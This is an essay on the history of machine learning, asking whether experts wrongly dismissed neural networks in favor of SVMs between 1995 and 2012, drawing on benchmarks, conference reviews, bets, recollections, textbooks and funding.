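# Why expert judgment underrated neural networks between 1995 and 2012

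## Neural networks, their rivals, and what it means to say experts underrated them

A neural network is a model built of layers of simple units joined by connections. A training procedure uses data to set the strengths of these connections, called weights. Almost all leading AI systems are now neural networks. Between about 1995 and 2012, most researchers in machine learning (the study of programs that improve with data) thought that other methods had overtaken them. The main rival was the support vector machine, or SVM, a classifier with a much tidier mathematical theory. In 2012 a neural network won the best-known contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and within a few years expert opinion had shifted in favor of neural networks.

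The episode matters today because governments, companies and the public are asking researchers when AI will reach some stated level of ability (AI timelines) and how hard it will be to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend (alignment difficulty). If specialists misjudged the most important method in their own field for more than fifteen years, perhaps their answers deserve less trust. But the misjudgment may have been smaller, or more excusable, than it looks in hindsight. To judge this, it helps to know how the two methods work and what exactly the experts are supposed to have got wrong.

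### How a layered network computes and learns

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave an example small enough to follow by hand. The task is to tell whether a row of six binary digits reads the same in both directions, as 100001 does and 100000 does not. No single digit is evidence either way, so adding up evidence digit by digit cannot work. The network therefore has two "hidden" units between its six inputs and its single output.

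Every hidden or output unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on that connection, adds the products to a constant (the bias), and passes the total x through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts it to a value between 0 (off) and 1 (on).

After training, the weights from the six inputs to one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The other hidden unit had almost the same weights with the signs reversed. When the input is 100001, the contributions to each hidden unit cancel to zero. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off, and the output unit, which has a bias of 6.4, turns on to indicate that the input is symmetrical. When the input is 100000, the first hidden unit receives 14.2 and turns on. Its connection to the output unit has a weight of −8.8, which more than cancels the bias, so the output drops to about 0.08, indicating that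 the input is not symmetrical. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, so the contributions cancel only when the two halves of the input mirror each other.

The network learned those numbers through training, which started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and adjusted them using backpropagation, a method that works out how each weight contributed to the error. One step with invented starting weights shows how this works. The input pattern is 100000, for which the output should be 0. The weight from the first input to the first hidden unit is 0.2, the weight from that hidden unit to the output is −0.3, and everything else is zero.

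The forward pass gives the hidden unit a value of 0.55 and the output a value of 0.46. The output is therefore 0.46 too high. Now work backwards:

- Multiply the gap of 0.46 by the slope of the S-curve at the output, about 0.25. The result, 0.114, is the rate at which the error (half the squared gap) grows with the output unit's total input.
- The later weight acted on a signal of 0.55, so its own rate is 0.114 × 0.55, or about 0.063.
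- To reach the earlier weight, carry the 0.114 back through the connection: 0.114 × (−0.3) = −0.034. Multiply by the slope at the hidden unit, again about 0.25, and by the input, which is 1. That gives about −0.0085.

Each weight then changes slightly in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the later weight goes from −0.3 to about −0.306 and the earlier one from 0.2 to about 0.201. Both changes lower the output on this pattern, as they should. The arithmetic is the chain rule from calculus, and it extends to any number of layers. In the real experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues added up these rates over all 64 possible patterns before each change, and carried over part of the previous change to speed up learning. The network needed 1,425 sweeps through the patterns.

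The hidden layer made this exciting. The perceptrons of the 1960s also had units between input and output, but people fixed the connections into those units by hand, and only the last layer learned. Backpropagation let the network form its own intermediate features. Rumelhart and colleagues said its most obvious drawback was that following the error downhill can end in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although a better set exists elsewhere. They added that in practice this very rarely did much harm, and that they had met it only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

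### What a support vector machine does differently

The SVM returns to the older arrangement of training only one layer of weights. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) set out the method, and *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended it to data that no boundary can separate perfectly. The designer chooses in advance which features to compute from each input. Training gives each feature one weight, and the sign of the weighted sum determines the class.

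Suppose the fixed list of features for the symmetry puzzle contains the six digits, their squares and all their pairwise products, 27 in total. For two binary digits a and b, the quantity a + b − 2ab is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so its sum over the three mirrored pairs counts the mismatches. A weighted sum of the listed features therefore solves the puzzle exactly, with no hidden layer to train. This works only because the list includes the products, since no weighted sum of the six digits alone would solve it.

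Usually many boundaries separate the training cases. The SVM takes the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training case on either side. Write φ(x) for the list of features of a case x, and y for its class, +1 or −1. Training then looks for the weights w and constant b that

minimize w·w, subject to y(w·φ(x) + b) ≥ 1 for every training case.

The margin on each side is 1 divided by the length of w, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. Only the cases that lie on the margin, called support vectors, determine the boundary, so removing any of the others doesn't change it.

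Training a support vector machine (SVM) is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one and training cannot get stuck at a worse solution. Boser and colleagues presented that as an important advantage over algorithms whose result depends on the starting conditions. Training the same SVM twice on the same data gives the same decision rule, whereas training the same network twice by backpropagation may produce different networks if the random starting weights differ.

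The feature list can also be very long. For an image of 256 pixels, Cortes and Vapnik used products of up to seven pixels at a time, which makes about 10^16 features. The computer never has to write them out, because training and classification use only the dot product of two feature lists, and a short formula called a kernel gives that directly from the two images, x and x′. For products of up to q pixels, the kernel is (x·x′ + 1)^q. In effect, the SVM classifies a new case by its similarity to stored training cases, and methods that work this way are called kernel methods. The SVM still generalized, meaning that it worked on data it had not seen, although a model with so many features would be expected to fit its training data and fail on new data. Vapnik had a theory of why a wide margin should prevent that failure.

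Early results for SVMs were also good. On handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,300 images for training and 2,000 for testing, Cortes and Vapnik reported error rates of 4.2 to 4.7% for SVMs that used products of two or more pixels. The best network with a single hidden layer had an error rate of 6.6%, and a five-layer network designed specially for digits had 5.1%. The SVMs' lead over the five-layer network was only 8 to 18 test images. A more striking result came from a larger set of 60,000 training images, where the SVM had an error rate of 1.1% with no built-in knowledge that the inputs were pictures. Cortes and Vapnik, quoting an earlier benchmark study, noted that it would do just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way.

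### From 1986 to 2012

The 1986 paper popularized backpropagation, which others had described earlier, and a wave of enthusiasm followed. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun built convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at every position in an image. By the mid-1990s banks were using these networks to read checks. At one point the networks read more than a tenth of all checks deposited in the United States, according to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

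The SVM, the method that displaced neural networks, came out of the same Bell Labs group, which had itself worked on those networks. Guyon, in *Data Mining History*, recalls that in 1991 "everybody was working on multi-layer Perceptrons", as people then called layered networks. Bernhard Boser was building special hardware for them. Guyon and Boser had three months left before a move to Berkeley, and Boser used the time to program a margin algorithm that Vladimir Vapnik had invented in the 1960s. Guyon suggested adding the kernel. Vapnik resisted at first because the idea came from a rival team at the same institute in Russia.

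Neural networks fell out of favor in the late 1990s. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write that machine-learning researchers largely abandoned them and that the vision and speech communities ignored them. They say researchers widely thought it infeasible to learn useful features in several stages with little prior knowledge, and commonly expected training to get trapped in poor local minima. These three are the best-known champions of neural networks and were writing after the method had succeeded, so their account of the opposition needs checking against what opponents said at the time. There had also been real disappointments, such as the poor results of attempts to extend LeCun's success to larger and more complex images.

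AI as a whole was also out of favor. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. But the neglect of neural networks was at least partly specific to them. The general slump began with the collapse of the market for expert systems, programs that apply rules written by hand. Neural networks were still attracting new interest well into the slump, in the mid-1990s, and SVMs gained ground during the same period.

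The revival began around 2006, when researchers backed by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research found a way to train deep networks (those with many layers). They first taught each layer to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, without labeled data. This helped to overcome what Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, call "the accepted wisdom that deep nets were hard to train". The revival spread to speech recognition from 2009. In 2012, a convolutional network won ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories, beating the previous year's winner, an SVM, by ten percentage points.

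Even then, the wider literature took time to change. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) found that the number of papers on neural networks grew by 3% a year from 2010 to 2014, and by 37% a year over the next three years.

### Who the experts were

The experts here are the people whose work put them in a position to judge neural networks: machine-learning researchers, researchers in vision, speech and language who might have used networks, and the statisticians both groups listened to. They did not all see the same evidence. Machine-learning researchers who gave up networks for SVMs had often tried both. Many computer vision researchers had never adopted networks, and if that was a mistake, it was a different kind. In speech, Bengio and colleagues point out, researchers with unusually powerful hardware had shown well before 2009 that networks could compete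 with the best methods for matching sound to fragments of speech.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were experts too, so the claim that experts underrated neural networks is about the majority of experts and how much attention they paid to a well-qualified minority.

### Three different claims

People who say that experts dismissed neural networks may be making any of three claims, and they often switch from one to another.

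One claim is that networks did not work best at the time. Benchmarks can settle this task by task. It was narrowly true on the postal digits in 1995. It also looks true of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests, since SVMs won both, but nobody entered a deep network in either year, so nobody knows what one would have scored.

Another claim is that networks would not work best later. This is a forecast, so it needs a date and conditions. A researcher who finds that networks lose with 7,300 training images has learned little about what will happen with 1.4 million, the size of the ImageNet contest set. This forecast is the claim that the events of 2012 contradicted.

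The last is that networks were not worth studying. Whether they were depends on the value of success as well as its probability. Suppose that in 1998 networks had a 10% chance of coming out on top by 2015. Betting against them would have been sensible, but a field with thousands of researchers would still have been foolish to have nobody working on them, given how valuable success would be.

So a researcher could accept the poor benchmark results and reject the forecast, as Geoffrey Hinton did for decades. Another could accept both and still want a few groups funded. Experts underrated neural networks only if they were more confident in the forecast, or more willing to withhold effort from the subject, than the evidence at the time justified, not if they merely reported correctly that the method was losing.

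### Judging confidence without probabilities

The usual standard for judging experts' confidence is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Checking this requires a fair number of stated probabilities, and the experts of 1995 to 2012 rarely gave any. Anyone who wants to know their beliefs has to infer them from their paper reviews, choices of thesis topics, course plans and remarks.

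Experts' choices and remarks are both hard to interpret. A doctoral student in 1998 with five years to produce results might sensibly choose SVMs while thinking it quite likely that networks would win by 2015. The choice mainly shows which method the student expected to produce results within five years. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, later wrote that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". That could express any or all of the three claims, and Li wrote it after the outcome was known. The Understanding AI article describes a 2008 Princeton course that left its writer with the impression that networks had become a backwater. This is decent evidence of how a leading department presented the subject, but it isn't quantitative.

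There is also only one outcome to score, and a thousand researchers who read the same papers and shared the same opinion made something closer to one forecast than to a thousand. If they privately gave networks a 10% chance, 2012 was a surprise that a well-calibrated person should expect one time in ten. If they gave networks one chance in a thousand, it is strong evidence of overconfidence. Whether they were overconfident therefore depends largely on how dismissive they were, and the best evidence of that is what they said and did before anyone knew the outcome.

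## What reviewers and leading researchers said

One of the best-known pieces of evidence from the period that neural networks had fallen from favor comes from Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), the leading machine-learning conference. In 2000, its organizers pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, according to *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 guide by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt for engineers who build systems to read documents. The correlation was positive for support vector machines, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, which are not neural networks) and variational methods (ways to approximate probabilities that are too hard to compute exactly).

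All three authors worked at Microsoft Research, and Platt had invented a standard algorithm for training SVMs, so they had no obvious bias against SVMs. But they were arguing for neural networks and had just set a record with one on handwritten digits. They were also repeating a remark other people had made three years earlier, and they didn't say how strong the correlation was, how many papers it covered or whether it held in other years. In 2017 the vision researcher Jitendra Malik, writing in Communications of the ACM, remembered the statistic as one of the field's inside jokes.

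Even if the correlation was real and large, it wouldn't show that reviewers were prejudiced, because the papers may have differed in quality. Suppose reviewers ignored the method and accepted half of the strong papers and a tenth of the weak ones. If half of the SVM papers were strong but only a fifth of the neural network papers were, reviewers would accept 30% of the SVM papers and 18% of the network papers. These numbers are invented, but the situation is quite plausible for 2000, because a new method with many open questions attracts ambitious researchers while an older one collects routine applications. Detecting prejudice would require comparing papers of equal quality, which the organizers' remark doesn't do. The remark is decent evidence that networks were out of fashion at NIPS, but only weak evidence that reviewers treated good papers on them unfairly.

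Simard and colleagues explained in 2003 why research on networks had slowed, and their account is valuable because it came nine years before the ImageNet result. They wrote that people thought training a network well took "arcane black magic", and that convolutional networks had never been popular with engineers, which they attributed to the difficulty of programming them. They replied that a simple network got the best results without special tricks, some of which had perhaps been needed only because computers used to be slow. These three well-placed researchers thought the obstacle was mostly practical, and they mentioned no theorem or failed experiment that had turned people away.

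Fashion at NIPS also differed from fashion elsewhere. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and "symbolic" AI (programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules), compared how many publications from each side other researchers were citing in each period. It drew on 106,278 publications that used terms such as "perceptron" or "artificial neural network" and 65,522 that used terms such as "expert system" or "logic programming". Neural networks pulled clearly ahead in the mid-1990s, just when machine-learning researchers were supposedly giving them up.

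This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because the count compares neural networks with symbolic AI, and SVMs belong to neither group. Networks could have gained on expert systems while losing to SVMs. The ratio would also have risen if work on expert systems had collapsed. But the count is still a reason not to take the views at one conference as the opinion of scientists in general.

### Two opinions from the 1990s

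In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed adaptive systems research at Bell Labs, made two bets, each for a dinner, with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs.

The first bet was about theory. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks, trained by backpropagation on large data sets, worked well. To count as understanding, the theory had to include clear conditions and bounds, that is, mathematical statements of when such a network will do well on new data and how large its error can be. Vapnik bet against this, but under a side clause he would also win if he worked out the theory himself.

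In the second bet, Vapnik predicted that nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind by 2005, and Jackel bet against him.

Each man lost the bet he had proposed. No one had produced a satisfactory theory by 2000. In 2005 people were still using networks much like those of 1995, for instance to detect credit card fraud. The digit recognizer that Simard and colleagues described in 2003 was also a convolutional network trained by backpropagation.

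These two bets are rare examples in this history of dated forecasts that could prove plainly false. Both men signed the first bet, which makes sense only if big networks work on large data sets, so even the founder of the rival method was not claiming in 1995 that networks performed badly. The men disagreed about whether anyone would be able to explain that performance and whether people would go on using networks.

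Vapnik's bet about 2005 doesn't necessarily mean he was very overconfident. A person who bets one dinner against another needs to be only a little more than 50% sure of winning, and colleagues also make bets for fun. But the claim that nobody would use such networks was extreme, because a single group still using them was enough to refute it. Anybody who gave that claim even odds must have been nearly certain of something milder, such as "most machine-learning researchers will have moved on", which was true by 2005.

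A single forecaster could therefore be right about what the field would do and wrong about the method. Vapnik also won the bet about theory but lost the one about use, so by 2005 there was direct evidence that people would keep using a method nobody could fully explain. Neither bet covered 2012, and after losing in 2005 Vapnik could still consistently have believed that networks would never again be the best method for anything important.

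The physicist David MacKay expressed a gentler doubt in the late 1990s. MacKay had worked on neural networks for years and was now teaching Gaussian processes, a kernel method that in effect draws a smooth curve through the data and estimates the uncertainty at each point. On many problems this did as well as a network. That was puzzling because enthusiasts in the 1980s had promised that networks would discover hidden features in data, which a smoothing method does not do. MacKay concluded that people had both over-hyped neural networks and underrated smoothing.

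MacKay thought that Gaussian processes would not solve the most interesting problems, such as discovering features. He also suspected that layered networks might not solve them either and that the field perhaps needed a fresh start. In hindsight he was too pessimistic about networks, but it is hard to call him dismissive, because he was openly unsure and still thought the goal was worth pursuing.

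### The paper LeCun withdrew in 2012

The best example of how reviewers treated a particular paper comes from the very end of the period. Yann LeCun and three colleagues submitted a paper on scene parsing, which means labeling every pixel of a photograph as sky, road, building and so on, to the 2012 meeting of CVPR, the main conference in computer vision. After reading the reviews, LeCun withdrew the paper in an angry letter to the organizers, which soon became public. According to LeCun, the reviewers had faulted the system for learning all its features rather than using any designed by hand.

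In *Feature Learning Escapades*, a memoir of working on deep learning as a doctoral student at Stanford, Karpathy (2014) recalled that vision researchers were skeptical and that deep learning papers had trouble getting into their conferences. He cited the letter as the famous example.

LeCun's side of the dispute is easy to check, at least as far as the paper's quality goes, because the team posted it online in February 2012. Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012), in *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, described a system that works roughly as follows:

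1. Make three copies of the photograph, at full, half and quarter size, and run the same convolutional network over each. Every pixel ends up with 768 numbers that describe its surroundings.
2. Separately, group similar neighboring pixels into small patches, then merge the patches into larger and larger ones. The result is a tree of segments, from tiny to the whole picture.
3. Have a second, smaller network estimate the mix of classes inside each segment. A segment that is all road is "pure", and one that is half road and half car is not.
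4. Give each pixel the label of the purest segment that contains it.

This system started from raw pixels, whereas most competing systems started from features that experts had designed. On the smallest of the three data sets, it had only 572 photographs to learn from in each round of testing.

The International Conference on Machine Learning, or ICML, accepted the paper that year. It is plainly the same work, with the same title, the same four authors and the same headline results. But Farabet and colleagues had made one revealing change. In February they had claimed record accuracy on all three data sets. In the ICML version they claimed records on two and "near-record" accuracy on the other, because they had added a competitor that the earlier version left out. With that competitor included, the shares of pixels labeled correctly were:

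| Data set | Best competing system | Farabet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Background (8 classes) | 81.9% | 79.5% |
| SIFT Flow (33 classes) | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Barcelona (170 classes) | 66.9% | 67.8% |

The network looks somewhat better on a measure that averages accuracy over classes, so that a large area of sky doesn't count for more than a small car. On that measure it beat the strongest competitor on Stanford Background by 74.3% to 72.4%. On SIFT Flow, a version trained to give all classes equal weight scored 46.0% against 29.4%, but its accuracy per pixel fell below the competitor's.

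The system's big advantage was speed, at about one second per image on an ordinary four-core processor. The fastest competitor with a comparable published time took 12 seconds, and the one that beat it on Stanford Background took more than a minute. Farabet and colleagues admitted in February that their newer computer might have given them an unfair edge, but a faster processor is unlikely to explain the whole of such a large gap.

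These results alone don't convince me that CVPR was wrong, even though a convolutional network won ImageNet about eight months later. The paper's system gained one or two percentage points on two data sets and lost slightly on the third, and reviewers often disagree about results like that. A reviewer who knew about the missing competitor could fairly have complained about it. The report of the reviewers' reasons comes from LeCun, who was annoyed with them, but if his account is accurate, they objected instead to what made the paper interesting, which was that a system with no hand-designed features had roughly matched the best systems that had them, in a fraction of the running time.

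ICML (2012) surveyed people about that year's meeting, and some of the rejected authors were also furious. One wrote that the conference was hurting the field by making reviewers judge work outside their area, and that the resulting reviews were often harsh and unjustified. Others complained that novel work almost never got in. ICML had accepted LeCun's paper after it was rejected elsewhere, yet it drew much the same protests from people with no particular connection to neural networks. Angry letters about rejection are normal, but LeCun's stood out because it made a specific objection that readers could compare with the published results.

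The vision community changed its mind quickly. *Learning Hierarchical Features for Scene Labeling* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2013) presented a fuller version of the approach in one of the field's leading journals. That June, in a CVPR workshop talk on scene understanding with deep learning, LeCun (2013) showed a slide listing the fields in which learned features had "caused revolutions".

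### What the champions of neural networks remember

Most stories about hostility to neural networks are recollections by their supporters, told after 2012, when the approach had already succeeded. They are often vivid, and some are probably accurate.

Yoshua Bengio's account is the most useful because it describes behavior as well as feelings. In Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, Bengio recalls having to pressure students to work on neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The students feared that reviewers would reject their papers because of the subject. According to Bengio, this did happen "quite a bit", with reasons such as "We don't do neural nets anymore". Such fear can keep people out of a field whether or not it is justified, and a count of rejections would miss the papers that students never wrote.

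LeCun's account is harsher. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* describes a "black period" when, as LeCun tells it, other researchers ignored and mocked neural networks and sometimes saw people like LeCun as "marginal crazy people". It also records that LeCun stopped working on networks between 1996 and 2002 and turned to image compression. If one of the method's most committed supporters spent six years on something else, a skeptical outsider could hardly have found the case for it overwhelming. The dates need some care because LeCun's long paper on reading documents with convolutional networks came out in 1998, though it presumably reported work that was already largely complete.

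Hinton's list of rejections goes roughly like this. NIPS turned down a paper on deep learning by his group because it had already accepted one on the subject, and two would be excessive. A reviewer told Bengio that papers about neural networks had no place at ICML. A CVPR reviewer turned down a paper by LeCun that beat the best existing results, saying it taught the reader nothing about vision because the system had learned everything.

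In Communications of the ACM, Hinton recalls that "People thought I was just completely crazy to be working on neural nets". He was describing graduate school in Edinburgh in the 1970s, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* had left many people with the impression that such networks were hopeless. Because the quotation describes an earlier slump, it isn't evidence of what anybody thought in 2000.

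The number of rejections on Hinton's list proves very little, because selective conferences turn down most of the papers they receive. If they reject three papers in four, a productive researcher who submits forty in a decade will collect about thirty rejections, and it would be surprising if none of them came with a foolish review. Nearly every senior scientist could tell three good stories about such rejections.

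Neural networks were a whole approach to machine learning, so "We already have one" was a strange reason to reject a paper on them. It is hard to imagine a committee in those years saying the same about SVMs. If the three stories are accurate, at least some reviewers were objecting to the subject rather than the paper, though the stories don't show how common this was.

We also know the opponents' views mainly from the recollections of the researchers they criticized. The reviewers were anonymous, and researchers who spent the 2000s confidently predicting that neural networks would fail have little reason to write about it. The researchers they criticized are also more likely to remember silly objections than careful ones.

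I think a less obvious gap is more important. In the same years, other researchers were surely defending other unfashionable methods, having papers rejected and complaining about closed minds, but their methods went nowhere and we rarely hear their stories. If reviewers rejected twenty unpopular ideas and only the neural network proved them wrong, their skepticism was usually right, despite one very serious mistake. If they rejected only two, they were wrong half the time. We can't tell which is closer to the truth from the winners' recollections, and the difference matters a great deal for any general lesson about expert judgment.

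The pioneers of neural networks disagree about what happened. Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton are wrong to say that vision researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks before 2012. He also argues that the three credit their own laboratories with a revival to which many others contributed.

### What the skeptics remember

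A few skeptics have also given their accounts. The most valuable comes from Malik, who had spent a career in computer vision and wrote in Communications of the ACM, "I was one of those skeptics". According to Malik, most of the field did not believe before 2012 that neural networks could compete with the features and systems that vision researchers designed by hand.

Malik doubted neural networks because of their results. Their remaining supporters had put much of their effort into unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels), which had not brought much success on the benchmarks that vision researchers cared about. Networks did well on small images of digits and objects, but the field regarded those data sets as toys. Malik remembers telling Hinton that convincing people would take good results on the real-world data sets they themselves used.

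Malik's position is much more respectable than the one in Hinton's stories. He said what evidence would change his mind, and it did when Hinton's group produced it. He likes to think that the conversation helped to inspire the ImageNet entry. This is also a recollection, written five years later by someone with a reputation for good judgment to protect, and having asked for better evidence makes him look better than having sneered would. But Malik had less to gain from his account than the winners had from theirs. His account also fits what other vision researchers remember. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, published in The Gradient, describes their field as "fairly skeptical" until the 2012 result.

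Karpathy's memoir supports Malik on one important point. In 2011, when Karpathy was an intern on the Google team that became Google Brain, everybody in deep learning was excited mainly about unsupervised learning. The network that won ImageNet a year later instead learned entirely from labeled photographs, much as networks had in the 1980s. Karpathy wrote that he "did not expect such an astronomical leap" and doubted that most of the community had. So people who were right to back neural networks were often backing the wrong version, and skeptics who found unsupervised learning unconvincing in 2011 had some justification.

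Cardon and colleagues drew on interviews with three French computer scientists who had taken part in the revival of neural networks, and kept them anonymous to print their words unpolished. One of them, a vision researcher, described the European vision conference of October 2012, where Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky presented the winning network to a packed room that included skeptics.

In this telling, the leading figures in vision looked for flaws in the result. One objected that the approach would fail to recognize objects within a scene. Someone asked whether the model could handle a shifted image, and Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, so LeCun stood up at the back and answered it. Fei-Fei Li asked LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he was delighted to reply that they were exactly the same.

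The interviewee clearly enjoys the story and exaggerates it, making Krizhevsky, a graduate student who had just won the contest, sound about 17 years old and ignorant of everything. All three interviewees were also on the winning side. But the researcher who tells this story also gives a thoughtful explanation of what upset the audience. They believed that a vision researcher should understand a system and be able to justify each part of it. They had spent ten years refining features on that principle, and a black box with a huge number of parameters had beaten them. On this account, they were defending an idea of good science as well as their careers.

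Malik was at the same workshop and remembers a calmer discussion. In his recollection, everyone was impressed, but they asked whether the result would carry over from naming the main object in a photograph to finding every object in it, whether it was too fragile for other groups to repeat, and what guaranteed that training would not end in a poor local minimum. These were reasonable questions about a single result, and both believers and skeptics went back to their laboratories to answer them. Within a year or two, by Malik's account, students and companies were training such networks reliably, and a modified version of the winning network had become the best system for detecting objects. There was still no full theoretical answer to the question about local minima, but few vision researchers were waiting for one.

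## What textbooks taught and funders paid for

Textbooks and funding decisions from before 2012 indicate roughly how seriously people took neural networks at the time. Hindsight could not have influenced them, whereas most recollections from the field's advocates and skeptics date from after 2012. A textbook author with limited pages decides which methods students will spend time on, and a funder decides which researchers can afford to continue.

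### Space in the textbooks

The standard introduction to AI in these years was *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the first edition, from 1995, neural networks appear in only one of 27 chapters, as the historian Thomas Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM. They had 25 pages, including a few on how the brain works, and the rest of the chapter covered Bayesian networks. Even this was a comeback, because Haigh also found that neural networks had disappeared entirely from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

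The second edition of Russell and Norvig, from 2003, reduced neural networks to a 13-page section of a chapter on statistical learning. The third, from 2010, covered them in ten pages. The book also kept growing, so their share of the main text fell from about 2.9% in the first edition to 1.3% in the second and just under 1% in the third.

Very little of that space went to the rival method, SVMs, which had no section in 1995, three pages in 2003 and four in 2010. The second edition expanded its coverage of probability much more, adding a chapter on reasoning about events that unfold over time. It also included a short case study of handwritten digit recognition in which the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best SVM 0.56%, so students had little reason to conclude from it that neural networks were useless.

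Specialist books on machine learning are a better guide to how the two methods compared, because their authors had room for both. Five are worth setting beside Russell and Norvig:

- Christopher Bishop's *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995) was for years the standard text on networks.
- Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) covered the whole field.
- *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by the Stanford statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, had editions in 2001 and 2009.
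- David MacKay, the physicist who had doubts about networks in the late 1990s, published *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* in 2003.
- Kevin Murphy's *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* came out in 2012, shortly before the ImageNet result.

| Textbook | Neural networks | SVMs and other kernel methods |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | 25 pages | no section |
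| Bishop, 1995 | the whole book | no chapter |
| Hastie and colleagues, 2001 | 24 pages | 40 pages, shared with related classifiers |
| Russell and Norvig, 2003 | 13 pages | 3 pages |
| MacKay, 2003 | 9 of 50 chapters, with 8 pages on multilayer networks | 14 pages, within those 9 chapters |
| Bishop, 2006 | 66 pages | 68 pages |
| Hastie and colleagues, 2009 | 28 pages | 42 pages, shared with related classifiers |
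| Russell and Norvig, 2010 | 10 pages | 4 pages |
| Murphy, 2012 | about 31 pages | about 64 pages |

Bishop's two books show the change in fashion most clearly. His 1995 book was entirely about neural networks, while his 2006 book gave them one chapter of fourteen. But that chapter was among the longest, only two pages shorter than the coverage of kernel methods. Bishop also argued in the book that a trained network can be much more compact than an SVM that performs equally well, and therefore faster to run on new data. Training a network, unlike training an SVM, is not a convex problem, but he thought the benefits often justified this drawback.

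Hastie and colleagues were less enthusiastic about neural networks. They complained about the hype that made networks seem magical, and told readers that they were simply nonlinear statistical models. The description was fair and useful to statisticians, but it gave readers no reason to expect anything special from networks. Still, in a table comparing several families of methods, they rated both networks and SVMs as good predictors that are hard to interpret. In 2009 they added a section on a 2003 NIPS contest that Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang had won with Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights.

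Murphy gave kernel methods about twice as much space as networks. He ended his book with a short chapter on deep learning, which shows that by the summer of 2012 a careful author thought the subject worth including but not yet central.

### Did a leading textbook leave out backpropagation?

Hinton reportedly complained in a 2012 lecture that a leading machine-learning textbook barely mentioned backpropagation. He apparently meant MacKay's. If so, he was right about backpropagation, but his complaint is misleading about the book as a whole. MacKay devoted one of its main parts to neural networks, including single neurons, Hopfield networks (which store memories as stable patterns of activity) and Boltzmann machines, which Hinton had helped to invent. MacKay gave only eight pages to layered networks of the kind that later won ImageNet. In those pages he named backpropagation as the efficient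 way to compute how the error changes with each weight and credited it to Rumelhart and colleagues, but he didn't work through it.

The next chapter, on Gaussian processes, is nearly twice as long, which fits his earlier doubts about layered networks. He still covered neural networks, though, and the book was a good guide to how they related to physics and probability.

### Depth was the real omission

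Page counts are an imperfect measure of opinion. An author may give a method many pages because it is hard to explain or has long been taught. SVMs, for example, require a good deal of mathematics about constrained optimization. Textbooks also lag behind research, so the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig reflects enthusiasm from around 1990, which makes the later decline look steeper.

Both Bishop in 2006 and Hastie and colleagues concentrated on networks with a single hidden layer, and Bishop spent only about two pages on convolutional networks. A student who mastered either book could have trained a small network competently in 2009 but would have had no reason to think that a much deeper one would do much better. The network that won ImageNet was a deep convolutional network, so these books gave little attention to the kind of network that turned out to matter most.

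Vision textbooks gave neural networks even less space. David Forsyth and Jean Ponce's *Computer Vision: A Modern Approach* (2003) covers them, including convolutional networks, in a section of a late chapter on finding objects with classifiers, immediately before SVMs. In Richard Szeliski's *Computer Vision: Algorithms and Applications* (2010), networks appear mainly as one of several ways to detect faces. Both books are largely about geometry, such as recovering the shape of a scene from several photographs, and networks had contributed little to that. Authors who saw the subject this way would naturally treat a learning method as one tool for one task.

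Textbooks therefore support a milder version of the story that Bengio and Hinton tell. Authors demoted neural networks from an exciting new approach to one respectable method among many. No student would have concluded from these books that networks had failed, but few of the books would have persuaded anyone to build a career on them.

### How CIFAR came to back Hinton

The best-known funder of neural networks in this period is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that funds groups of researchers who stay at their own universities. Hinton told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he moved to Toronto in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. *It's only impossible until it's not*, CIFAR's timeline of its history, says that its first program began in 1983 and concerned AI and robotics. The timeline describes about a decade of work under that program, and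 the government department that helps fund CIFAR dates its current support for AI from 2004. So CIFAR seems to have had no AI program for much of the time when neural networks were least popular.

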